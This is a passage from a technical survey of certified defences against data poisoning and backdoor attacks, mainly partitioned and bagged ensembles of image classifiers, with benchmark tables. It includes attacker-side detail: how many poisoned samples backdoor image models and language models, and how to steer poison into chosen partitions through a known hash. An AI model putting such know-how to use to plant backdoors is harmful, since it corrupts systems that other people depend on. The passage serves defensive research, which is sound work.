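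The proof makes no assumption about the test image, so it holds for any trigger, including a patch, a reflection or a warp of the whole image. It also covers clean-label attacks and attackers who know the hash, because it allows for the most damaging choice of examples.

The proof works in both directions, so the defender can use the guarantee without the clean training set, by counting the votes of the ensemble trained on the possibly poisoned data. If those votes give a radius of nine and the attacker made at most nine changes, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same label.

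The guaranteed label can still be wrong. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, state that if the ensemble trained on clean data classifies the triggered image correctly, the poisoned ensemble does too, as long as the number of poisoned examples is within the radius. A trigger that hides the important part of a picture may cause the clean ensemble to misclassify it, and the poisoned ensemble is then guaranteed to give the same wrong label within that radius. Methods that also limit the effect of the trigger itself need a different kind of training, with random noise added to the images.

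Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy on ordinary test images, which can overstate the protection against a large trigger. The difference is slight for a small trigger. When Liu and colleagues tested a related kind of ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a 2×2 white patch in the corner, the average certified radius for correctly classified images was 20.7 without the patch and 20.3 with it.

### What the split costs in accuracy

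Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The median certified radius in the table is the largest number of changes to the training set at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Data set | k | Average examples per member | Average member's accuracy | Ensemble's clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
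| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Clean accuracy falls as k rises, because each member has fewer examples to learn from. The loss is small on MNIST, where a member trained on just 20 digits is right about half the time and the vote corrects most of the remaining errors. It is severe on CIFAR-10. Even with 50 members, the ensemble is about 25 points less accurate than the ResNet-18 that Qiao and colleagues trained on the whole data set, although part of that gap comes from the different network. Doubling k on GTSRB lowered clean accuracy by 33 points, probably because there are 43 classes and each member sees only about nine images per class.

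A larger k raises the maximum radius, k/2, but can lower the radius for a typical image. The radius is roughly k/2 times the winner's lead as a share of the votes. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold increase in k, from 50 to 250 members, reduced the lead at the median from about 36% of the votes to about 4%. With 1,000 members there is no median radius, because the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images even without an attack.

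These radii are small compared with real attacks on CIFAR-10. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned examples among 50,000, but that is still far more than nine. If an attacker's 75 images fell at random into 50 partitions, about 39 partitions would contain at least one. The proof assumes a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a member's vote, but one or two triggered images among a thousand may well be too few to plant a backdoor. An ensemble can therefore resist attacks well beyond its certified radius, but tests with real triggers are needed to show whether it does.

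Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who change labels but not images. All the members share one feature extractor, a network that learns to describe images without using labels, and only the labels are split between them. With k = 1,000 on CIFAR-10, this ensemble reached 89.0% clean accuracy and a median radius of 392 label changes. A member can therefore do well with 50 labels if it doesn't also have to learn image features from the same 50 images. The guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary backdoors, because the shared extractor would be trained on the attacker's triggered images.

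### Letting members share examples

DPA's proof pessimistically assumes that every poisoned example lands in the training data of a member that votes for the leading class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduced this pessimism by training several members on each example.

Finite Aggregation first splits the data into k × d small parts, then trains k × d members on d parts each. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 parts and 800 members. As in DPA, each member trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and each example reaches 2% of the members. That 2% is now 16 members, and usually some of them already vote for another class.

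Suppose ten of the 16 models vote for the leading class, four for its rival and two for other classes. If a poisoned example switches all 16 votes to the rival, the leader loses ten votes and the rival gains 12, so the lead shrinks by 22. If all 16 models had voted for the leader, the lead would have shrunk by 32. The defender calculates this reduction for each of the 800 parts and assumes that the attacker poisons the parts where it is largest.

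On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy against ten changes to the training set rose from 46.4% with DPA to 50.3% with Finite Aggregation. The largest gain was 4.8 points, on GTSRB with k = 100. Clean accuracy hardly changed (70.2% for DPA and 70.4% for Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10), because each model was trained on as much data as in DPA.

The gain is modest, considering that the defender had to train 1,600 networks instead of 50 in the CIFAR-10 test. To isolate the effect of the new proof, Wang and colleagues also applied DPA's cruder calculation to the same 1,600 networks. The new proof gave 38% of test images a larger radius, but the average increase was only 1.2 examples.

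All the members also have to classify every new image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) questions whether they need to be full-sized networks, since each learns from so little data. It also describes Temporal Aggregation, which instead trains members on examples from different periods. This gives a guarantee against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough.

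Certified accuracy somewhat understates how well all these defences resist backdoors, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image. A backdoor has to work on many images with one set. Wang and colleagues measured the difference for a single change on CIFAR-10, using DPA with k = 50. Certified accuracy was 67.9%, but no single change could bring accuracy over the whole test set below 68.8%. The difference could be greater for larger attacks, though calculating it takes a lot of computation.

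### A run-off between the top two classes

A hard vote ignores how the members that backed a losing class scored the two leading ones. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information by adding a second round. In the first round, each member votes for its highest-scoring class. In the second, every member votes for whichever of the top two classes from the first round it scored higher.

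In the earlier example, eight members voted for neither "dog" nor "truck". If six of them prefer "dog", the second round ends 36 to 14, and the attacker must change 11 votes to force a tie instead of nine.

The certified radius is harder to calculate than for a single vote, because the attacker has more ways to change the prediction. They could lift two other classes above "dog" so that it misses the second round. In the example, this would take at least 14 changes, because each one takes a vote from "dog" but can help only one of the two challengers. They could also lift a third class past "truck" and have it beat "dog" in the second round. The radius depends on whichever route needs the fewest changes. It stays at 11 in the example if "dog" wins ties and does at least as well head to head against every other class as it does against "truck".

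The method needs no extra networks and also works with Finite Aggregation. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with d = 16 for Finite Aggregation.

| Method | k = 50, 10 changes | k = 50, 20 changes | k = 250, 20 changes | k = 250, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 46.4% | 19.4% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 48.9% | 19.9% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
| DPA with run-off | 49.1% | 21.3% | 37.9% | 17.5% |
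| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 51.2% | 22.1% | 40.7% | 20.5% |

The run-off improved DPA more than Finite Aggregation did in all four cases, with a sixteenth as many networks. With k = 250, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation. The gains are small but unlikely to be chance, because certified accuracy against ten changes varied by only about 0.2 points over 16 repetitions with k = 50.

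A large k also looks better by this measure than by median radius. Against 20 changes, DPA certifies 34.0% of images with 250 members and 19.4% with 50. Using 250 members still lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points. The run-off can also lower clean accuracy slightly, because it counts votes from members that may have learned little about either of the two leading classes.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger improvement of 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but almost none of it comes from the run-off. They trained 32 networks, differing only in their random seeds, on each of 50 partitions and averaged the scores within each partition to get one vote. The proof still holds because a poisoned example can affect only the vote of its own partition. Against 20 changes, this ensemble had a certified accuracy of 47.0% without the run-off and 47.6% with it, compared with 19.9% for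 Finite Aggregation.

The extra seeds may not explain the improvement either. With 16 networks per partition, certified accuracy without the run-off was only 26.0%, so doubling the number to 32 apparently added 21 points. The same doubling changed accuracy by less than one point on GTSRB, as did going from eight to 16 networks on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions. The 27-point gain comes from one unusual setting and needs repeating.

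### Members that learn from fewer examples

Changing how the votes are counted leaves the main problem, which is that each member has too little data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defence can avoid this problem. They conjecture that if even the best learning method needs n clean examples to classify an image accurately, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. With N/n poisoned examples, a random sample of n training examples would contain one on average. They proved the conjecture for several simplified classification problems, but not in general.

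DPA comes close to this limit if its members use the best learning method. With n examples per member there are N/n members, and the certified radius is half the number of members multiplied by the winner's lead. If the conjecture is right, a better voting rule can improve the result only by a constant factor, and much larger gains require members that need fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tested stronger data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. Members trained this way were about as accurate as the original ones while using half as much data on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB. The defender could therefore increase k, the number of members, without making them less accurate. At similar certified accuracy, the ensemble could tolerate roughly twice as many changes to the training data on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as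 many on GTSRB.

They attribute the improvement to augmentation alone, but they also changed the training. The new members trained for 600 passes through their data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, compared with 200 for the originals, and used smaller batches and a lower learning rate. The results support the idea that members should learn from fewer examples, but don't show how much of the gain came from augmentation.

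A pre-trained encoder helps much more, because each member only has to learn which of the encoder's features go with which label. Liu and colleagues used the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a single layer on top of it for each of 1,000 members.

They tested it with bagging, in which each member trains on a random sample and several members can share a poisoned example. The figures below therefore show how an encoder can help members with little data, and are not results for DPA. Average radius is the average number of poisoned examples the ensemble provably tolerates on correctly classified images with the white-patch trigger. STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet are photo datasets with 10 and 200 classes, respectively.

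| Clean accuracy / average radius | ResNet-18 members trained from scratch | Members on a CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.6% / 20.3 | 90.7% / 357.5 |
| STL10 | 55.9% / 5.0 | 97.9% / 69.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7.2% / 0.06 | 62.9% / 19.4 |

The encoder improved accuracy and protection far more than any change to the vote did. It also lets a large ensemble run with little computation, because the encoder processes each image once and the members add only their small final layers. On STL10, storing all 1,000 members took about 21 megabytes. When Liu and colleagues adjusted a separate copy of the encoder for each member, storage rose to about 338 gigabytes, but accuracy and protection hardly changed.

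With features this good, the defender may not need an ensemble of models. Liu and colleagues also tried a vote among the training images whose features were closest to those of the test image. On CIFAR-10, this vote reached a clean accuracy of 86.5% and an average radius of 962, nearly three times that of bagging. A poisoned image can displace only one neighbour, whereas in bagging it can influence several of the ensemble's models.

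The weakness is the shared encoder. The radius covers only changes to the labelled training set, not to the 400 million images used to train the encoder, which Liu and colleagues assume to be clean. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the encoder, the trigger changes the features that every member receives, and all the votes can switch together. Splitting the labelled data does not prevent this. Even a clean encoder can have weaknesses that all the members inherit, like those Pawlak and colleagues found in merged CLIP-based classifiers.

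### Certificates that look inside the members

Recent work questions whether the data must be split so much. DPA's proof treats each member as a black box and assumes that one changed example can flip its vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many training labels an attacker would have to change to move each member's vote to each other class. Their method, EnsembleCert, then finds the fewest label changes that would switch enough votes to change the result.

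In the example with 30 votes to 12, the attacker has to move ten votes if the leader wins ties. DPA assumes that one label change can move a vote, so this takes ten changes. If moving each vote took three changes, the attacker would need 30, and the certified radius would rise from nine to 29.

The advantage is greatest when there are few partitions, because a member's vote is harder to change when it has more training data. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten members had a median radius of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 members. On MNIST, the median was 356 for 12 members and 82 for 1,200. These medians include only correctly classified images, so they can't be compared directly with Levine and Feizi's. The pattern appeared when strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, made the members' votes hard to change. With weak regularisation, adding partitions increased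 the radius.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues then certified a single model trained on all the data. It had a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model trained on partitions. When the task was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% against attacks large enough to reduce the best ensemble's certified accuracy to zero. Splitting the data made the models easier to attack in these tests, but it allows a proof of robustness when the defender cannot calculate how robust each member is.

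For now, that calculation is possible only in limited cases. The main results apply to infinitely wide networks, which behave like simpler mathematical models, and the certificates hold only approximately for real networks. For networks of ordinary width, the team used a 2025 method that bounds how far changed labels can move the weights during training, but they describe the bounds as very loose.

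DPA's black-box proof is much easier to carry over to other settings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of linked items, where the attacker can tamper with links as well as labels. The paper also separates data known to be clean from data that may be poisoned. An image defender could do the same and give every member a small set of trusted images. This would not weaken the proof, which requires only that each example an attacker could have touched reach a single member. It would help most when k is large and each partition is small.

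EnsembleCert's certificates cover attackers who change labels but not those who add or alter images, so they don't apply to ordinary backdoors. They also rely on features learned from the unlabelled training images, which the defender has to trust. A similar calculation for triggered images would show how much of DPA's loss of clean accuracy is necessary.

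## Partitioned ensembles tested with real triggers

A partitioned ensemble may resist attacks well beyond its certified radius. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA against actual backdoors on ImageNet. Its training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10's. They shrank the photographs to 64×64 pixels to make training manageable.

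### What the split costs on ImageNet

The table shows top-1 accuracy, which counts only a classifier's first choice, for a single model and for ensembles of k members.

| k | Images per member | Images per class, per member | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 1,281 | 52.53% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 427 | 35.92% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 320 | 32.06% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 183 | 25.96% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 142 | 23.57% |
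| 16 | 80,000 | 80 | 18.29% |

Splitting the data into three parts lowers accuracy by 16.6 points, almost as much as going from three parts to 16. The 16-member ensemble classifies about a third as many images correctly as the single model. Each member of Levine and Feizi's 50-member CIFAR-10 ensemble also trained on about 100 images per class, but had only ten classes to tell apart, and that ensemble reached 70.2% accuracy.

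These figures combine the effect of giving each member less data with the effect of voting, which corrects some of the members' mistakes. To separate the two, Wang and Feizi also trained one model on the fraction of the data that each member receives. With a third of the data, that model was 32.88% accurate. Removing two thirds of the images therefore lowered accuracy by 19.7 points, and voting among three members recovered only 3.0 points.

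If that model is typical of the members, the vote removed less than 5% of their errors, whereas Ju and colleagues' vote among four CIFAR-10 networks removed about a fifth. A vote among three models can correct one model's mistake only when the other two agree on the right answer. With 1,000 classes and members this weak, all three must often give different answers, and the vote is then no better than picking a member at random. A larger ensemble probably gains more from voting, but its members are also less accurate.

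### Choosing the number of members

A defender needs some way to choose k without training an ensemble of every size. Wang and Feizi propose the data-to-complexity ratio:

ratio = N / n

N is the size of the training set, and n is the sample complexity, the number of examples a model needs to reach the accuracy the defender wants. The ratio estimates the largest number of members an ensemble can have while keeping that accuracy. If the training set is ten times as large as one model needs, the defender can split it into about ten parts and still give each member enough examples.

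The ImageNet results provide a simple check. If a defender accepts an accuracy of 32.88%, one model can reach it with a third of the data, so the ratio is three. The ensemble with three members is above that target, at 35.92%, and the ensemble with four is just below it, at 32.06%. A defender who wants to keep the full 52.53% has a ratio close to one and so cannot use an ensemble.

The estimate takes little computation, because training one network on a third of the data takes about a third as much as training it on all the data. It is slightly pessimistic when voting improves accuracy a lot, since the ensemble can then reach the target even if its members don't. It also depends on the training method, since stronger augmentation or a pre-trained encoder lowers n, which raises the ratio.

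If the lethal dose conjecture is right, a data set too small for an ensemble to protect is also hard to protect with any other defence that must work against every possible attack. However, the ratio does not predict how well an ensemble will resist a particular trigger, and a value of k that preserves accuracy may be far too small to stop the backdoor.

### Narrower members

Partitioning doesn't slow training, because each image goes to only one member, but it does slow classification. Wang and Feizi reduced this slowdown by making the members narrower, so that each layer computes fewer feature maps (channels).

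Narrowing the networks saves a lot of computation because the work in a typical layer is proportional to the number of input channels multiplied by the number of output channels. Halving the width cuts the computation to about a quarter. If a defender divides the width by the square root of k, the whole ensemble needs about as much computation per image as one full-width network. With 16 members, each would have a quarter of the usual width and need a sixteenth of the computation. Training the ensemble would take about a sixteenth as much computation as training one full-width network for the same number of passes through the data. The time saved is usually smaller, because graphics cards run narrow networks less efficiently.

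A narrow network has less capacity, so narrowing suits a partitioned ensemble better than one whose members all train on the full data set.

### How often the triggers still worked

Wang and Feizi then poisoned the training set with patches of different sizes. With 1,000 equally sized classes, including images already in the target class changes the ASR by at most 0.1 points.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of training set | ASR, one model | ASR, 16 members |
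|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patch | 32 | 0.0025% | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16×16 patch | 1,281 | 0.1% | 99.49% | 99.00% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67.36% | 0.35% |

The same ensemble almost eliminated one backdoor, weakened another and had practically no effect on the third, for which the attacker used a large patch and 0.1% of the data. A classifier without a backdoor would choose the target class for about 0.1% of images if its errors were evenly spread, so the 0.35% for the nearly eliminated backdoor is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce.

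The single model had almost the same ASR with 32 large patches as with 1,281 single-pixel triggers. A defender who tested only that model would have judged the two attacks about equally strong, but against the ensemble one was 64 times as successful as the other. Patch size matters here because a 16×16 patch covers a sixteenth of a 64×64 image, and a network can learn it from very few examples.

In all three cases, clean accuracy falls from 52.53% to 18.29%. On the defence effectiveness rate that Wu and colleagues use, where having no defence scores 0.5, the 16-member ensemble scores about 0.66 against the single pixel, 0.57 against the 32 patches and 0.33 against the 1,281 patches. In the last case, the defence removes about two thirds of the model's correct answers on clean images and provides no protection.

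### Poisoning overfitting

Partitioning leaves the poisoning rate roughly unchanged. If 0.1% of the whole training set carries a trigger, then about 0.1% of each partition does too. What changes is the number of poisoned images that a member sees. For k = 16:

32 / 16 = 2 poisoned images per member

1,281 / 16 ≈ 80 poisoned images per member

Wang and Feizi argue that the defence works in practice because networks generalise less easily from a few poisoned images than from many, even at the same poisoning rate. They call this poisoning overfitting. As in ordinary overfitting, a member with two poisoned images in its training set can fit their false labels by memorising details of those pictures, without learning to associate the trigger with the target class. With many poisoned images, learning the trigger becomes the easier way to fit the labels.

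The number of poisoned images needed to backdoor a member depends on the trigger. Eighty per member were plenty for the 16×16 patch but far too few for the single pixel. An average of two per member was often, but not always, too few even for the patch. If the 32 images fall at random into 16 partitions, about two partitions receive none and about two receive four or more.

Adding members to the ensemble dilutes a larger attack but leaves each member with less training data. To bring 1,281 poisoned images down to two per member, the ensemble would need about 640 members. Each would have about 2,000 training images, or two per class, and could hardly learn to classify anything. If a trigger needs m poisoned images to work on one member, an attack spread randomly across k members needs roughly k × m. Doubling the number of members therefore only doubles the number of images the attacker must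 poison, and it lowers the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images.

A demonstration in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, applies the same idea to a clean-label attack. It draws 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and poisons a third of the nines, roughly 330 images, with a version of Turner and colleagues' method. It then compares one small network with DPA ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 members, in which each member receives about 33, 16 and 11 poisoned images respectively. The ensembles are somewhat more resistant to triggered digits than the single network, but clean accuracy falls slightly as the ensemble grows.

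This fits the ImageNet results, but it is a teaching example with one attack on an easy data set. It measures how many triggered digits the classifier labels correctly, so it counts successful attacks together with ordinary errors. Each member trains for only ten passes through its own partition, so a member with a thirtieth of the data makes about a thirtieth as many weight updates as the single network, and that alone could weaken the backdoor.

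### How much the vote adds

Poisoning overfitting is a property of small training sets and doesn't require an ensemble. A defender could discard fifteen sixteenths of ImageNet, train one network on the rest and dilute the poison just as much. Adding the vote might then lower the ASR further or raise it. Measuring the vote's effect requires the ASR of a single member, but Wang and Feizi report ASR only for the full-data model and the ensembles. This is a gap, since they did compare single members with ensembles on clean accuracy.

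The target class needs about half the votes to win only if the other members mostly agree on the true label. ImageNet members trained on 80,000 images each are often wrong, and their votes can scatter over many of the 1,000 classes. If no other class gets more than three votes on an image, four votes for the target class are enough to win.

The measured ASR of 22.5% is consistent with different success rates against individual members, depending on how many votes the attacker needs. If the trigger works on each of the 16 members independently and with the same probability, that probability is about 44% when the attacker always needs nine votes. When four votes are enough, it is only about 15%, and voting makes the attack more successful than it would be against one member.

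The result for the single-pixel trigger is less ambiguous. Under the same assumption of independence, an ensemble ASR of 0.35% would mean that the trigger worked on each member no more than about 23% of the time, even if the attacker always needed nine votes. The full-data model had an ASR of 67.36%, so most of the improvement must have come from lower ASRs in the individual members rather than from voting.

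Changing the network can also weaken a backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that, among models that learn to match images with text, larger and more accurate ones were easier to backdoor. The ensemble's members are a different kind of model, but the result suggests that narrowing them may contribute to a lower ASR. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that one clean-label backdoor attack succeeded 69% of the time against the small network on which its inventors had tested it and 18% of the time against a ResNet-18. That 51-point drop is larger than the ensemble's effect on the attack with 32 patches.

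Testing a single member with the same width, data and training as the others would settle most of this. Testing all 16 members separately would be better, because it would also show whether the backdoor is confined to the few that happened to receive the most poisoned images.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Poisoning overfitting implies that the number of poisoned images matters more to an attacker than their share of the data. Research on image-text models supports this across a wide range of training set sizes. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* reports that 300 poisoned examples produced about the same ASR in a training set of 50,000 examples as in one of three million. With 75 poisoned examples, the ASR stayed high in training sets of up to a million examples but fell at two and three million. Clean data can therefore weaken a small attack somewhat. Because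 partitioning gives each ensemble member fewer clean images as well as fewer poisoned ones, each poisoned image that reaches a member may be slightly more effective than it would have been in the full data set.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 250 were, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning tests for *SilentCall* (2026), fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor with an ASR of 90%, even when they made up nearly half of the training data.

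The evidence from ordinary image classifiers is less consistent. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, which partitioning reduces for each member. They found no consistent trend across four attacks, though all four should have weakened as the data shrank if poisoning overfitting were universal. Two of the attacks were backdoors, including Turner and colleagues' clean-label method, and the other two targeted individual images without a trigger. They concluded that the poisoning rate is a poor way to compare attacks, because the same rate can give very different results depending on the size of the data set.

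The number of poisoned images probably matters most when it is near the minimum a network needs to learn the trigger. Well above that number, removing some makes little difference, as when each member trains on 80 images with large patches. In clean-label attacks, the attacker's alterations to the pictures also affect how strongly a network relies on the trigger. The ImageNet table covers only two patch sizes, too few to predict how well a reflection, a warp or a faint overlay would work as a trigger.

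### An attacker who plans for the partitions

A random spread of poisoned images across partitions favours the defender. An attacker who knows that Levine and Feizi's hash adds up pixel values can move an image to the next partition by raising one colour value in one pixel by one level, which no one would notice.

The attacker can therefore concentrate the poison in only as many members as the attack needs. Instead of putting two of the 32 poisoned images in each of 16 members, the attacker could put eight in each of four members, or three or four in each of nine. With the 1,281 single-pixel images, the attacker could put about 142 in each of nine members, or 320 in each of four, instead of 80 in each of the 16. Whether 142 or 320 would be enough is unknown, but the very low ASR for this trigger comes from an attack that spread the poison over more members than necessary.

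The certificate still covers this attacker, but with 16 members the certified radius is at most eight, so all three attacks in the ImageNet test exceed it. Where those attacks failed, the result is evidence about the triggers used and how they were placed.

The defender could make it harder to concentrate poisoned images in chosen partitions by mixing a secret number into the hash that assigns them. This would not weaken the proof. The attacker would then have to spread the poison and rely on chance for enough members to receive enough poisoned images to implant the backdoor.

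### Who loses accuracy

Some subgroups may lose more accuracy on clean images than the average suggests. Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, compared several defences on robustness and on differences in accuracy between subgroups. Some defences against poisoning find and remove suspicious examples, while others, such as partitioning, use training methods that work without finding them. Many of the defences they tested made models more robust but less fair between subgroups. A later version, *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias of Deep Learning Models* (2023), reaches the same conclusion.

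Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), the guide to a software test-bed for attacks and defences, describes one way to measure such differences. A separate pre-trained network turns each image into a set of features, and the software uses them to divide every class into typical images and outliers. The bias for a class is then:

bias = m₁ / c₁ − m₂ / c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of images in the two subgroups, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers that the classifier labels correctly. A value of zero means the classifier is equally accurate on both.

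Suppose a class has 800 typical test images and 200 outliers. A single model classifies 720 of the typical images and 140 of the outliers correctly, so its accuracy is 86% and its bias is 0.20. An ensemble gets 680 and 90 right. Its accuracy is 77%, nine points lower, but its bias doubles to 0.40 because accuracy falls by 25 points on the outliers and only 5 on the typical images. Bias should be reported alongside the accuracies, since a classifier that is equally bad on both subgroups has a bias of zero. The subgroups also depend on which images a single network treats as typical, so they may not match any group that people care about.

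Partitioning can cause this kind of harm because it reduces the number of rare images each member trains on, just as it reduces the number of poisoned ones. Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. Sixteen partitions would leave three or four of these in each. A member could memorise them and still use a land background to predict a landbird. Voting wouldn't correct this mistake, since nearly all the members would make it.

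Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem with filters in *Like Oil and Water*, using Waterbirds and photographs of faces. The filter they studied removes training images that affect the network unusually, which can include rare but legitimate images as well as poisoned ones. In one case, accuracy on the worst-affected group fell from 55% to 41% when the filter removed its images. Partitioning keeps every image, so these figures don't measure its effect, but they show that a defence can harm a small group.

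A defender might try to help the rare groups by repeating hard-to-learn images during training, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that this can also help the attacker. On Waterbirds, one method for finding such images selected 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and 98.5% of the images poisoned with a backdoor. Across their tests, repeating or otherwise emphasising the selected images raised attack success by 15 to 97 points. In a partitioned ensemble, this remedy would expose each member more often to its few poisoned images, and could undo some of the protection that comes from having so few. Adding a filter did not solve the problem, because a filter strict enough to stop the attack removed too many of the rare images for the remedy to work, while a lenient one left enough poisoned images for the remedy to amplify.

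## Ensembles trained on random, noisy samples of the data

When a hash assigns each image to a member, an attacker who knows the hash can target particular members with poison. Random sampling prevents this. In bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, the defender draws k examples at random for each member, with replacement, from the whole training set. A sample can therefore contain the same example twice, and different samples overlap. A hard vote then decides the label. Engineers have used bagging since the 1990s to make classifiers more accurate. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that it also limits the damage from poisoned data.

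### What small samples guarantee

If 1% of the training set is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples contains no poison with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. For a sample of 50 the figure is 60.5%. Members with clean samples vote as they would have done without the attack. At worst, all the other members switch from the leading class to its closest rival, which shrinks the lead by twice their share of the vote. If an attacker replaces r of the n training examples, the prediction therefore cannot change as long as

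p₁ − p₂ > 2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the vote for the leading class and the runner-up. With 1% of the data poisoned and samples of 50, the right-hand side is 79%, so a 90% to 10% vote is guaranteed safe but an 85% to 15% vote is not. With samples of 100, the right-hand side is 127%, so even a unanimous vote has no guarantee.

Jia and colleagues proved that this is the best possible guarantee without assumptions about how the ensemble's models learn. They also derived guarantees against attackers who add or delete training examples. Deleting examples does the least harm, because it only shrinks the clean training set.

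Random samples have an advantage over partitions of the same size. Levine and Feizi split MNIST into 1,200 partitions of about 50 digits and trained one model on each, so an attacker who adds one image to each of 600 partitions controls half the votes. If each model were instead trained on a random sample of 50 digits, those 600 images would reach only about 39% of the models, because some samples would contain several of the images.

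Bagging's drawback is that its guarantee is statistical. The vote shares in the formula are averages over every possible sample, so the defender can only estimate them from a limited number of trained members. Jia and colleagues calculated cautious limits on the shares that hold for all 10,000 test images at once with 99.9% confidence. The ensemble abstains when these limits cannot separate the top two classes. With 1,000 members, even a unanimous vote counts as a share of only about 98%.

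On MNIST, an ensemble of 1,000 classifiers, each trained on a sample of 100 images, reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 arbitrary changes to the training set. On the easier task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, certified accuracy was 96.95% against 50 changes among 13,007 training images. Three earlier certified methods scored zero in the same test. They trained every classifier on the entire data set, so every classifier received all the poisoned data.

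Larger samples raised accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the poison increased. This tradeoff is worse on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn from. Jia and colleagues used samples of 500 there by default, compared with 30 on MNIST. For 1,000 members trained on samples of 500, the formula gives a radius of at most 65 changed images, even when the vote is unanimous. That is fewer than the 75 poisoned images in Turner and colleagues' attack, and the typical image has a much smaller radius.

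Jia and colleagues used features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which let them reduce the samples to 100 and substantially raise certified accuracy. As with the CLIP encoder, the guarantee then depends on the pre-trained network being clean.

### One attack against the whole test set

As with partitions, certified accuracy is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose new poisoned examples for every test image. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates a collective certificate, which is an upper bound on how many predictions a single attack can change. The defender records which models in the ensemble were trained on each example and how each model votes on each test image. A solver then searches for the r training examples that would change the most predictions if every model trained on any of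 them voted as the attacker wished. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that would still be classified correctly under that attack.

An exact search takes too long for a large test set because the time grows exponentially with the number of images. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the losses. The guarantee is still valid but weaker, because the calculation assumes the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned examples for each group. If each group contains only one image, the method gives the ordinary certificate.

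The calculation requires fixed samples and repeatable training, and it covers attackers who know which members train on each example. Such an attacker can exploit random sampling because some images go to many more members than others. If 200 members each draw 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, an image goes to four members on average, but about ten images will go to 13 or more by chance, and the attacker would tamper with those first.

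Hash bagging prevents any image from having such unusual influence. In the same example, the defender would use four hashes, each splitting the data into 50 parts, and train one member on each of the 200 parts. An added image then reaches exactly four members. An altered one can reach eight, because each hash may move it to a different part. With a single hash, the method is the same as DPA. With four hashes, an attacker still needs to add only 25 images to reach half of the 200 members, the same number as with DPA and 50 partitions. But using several hashes lets the defender choose the number of members and the sample size independently. In tests on four data sets, Chen and colleagues found that hash bagging gave stronger certificates than random sampling, with comparable accuracy.

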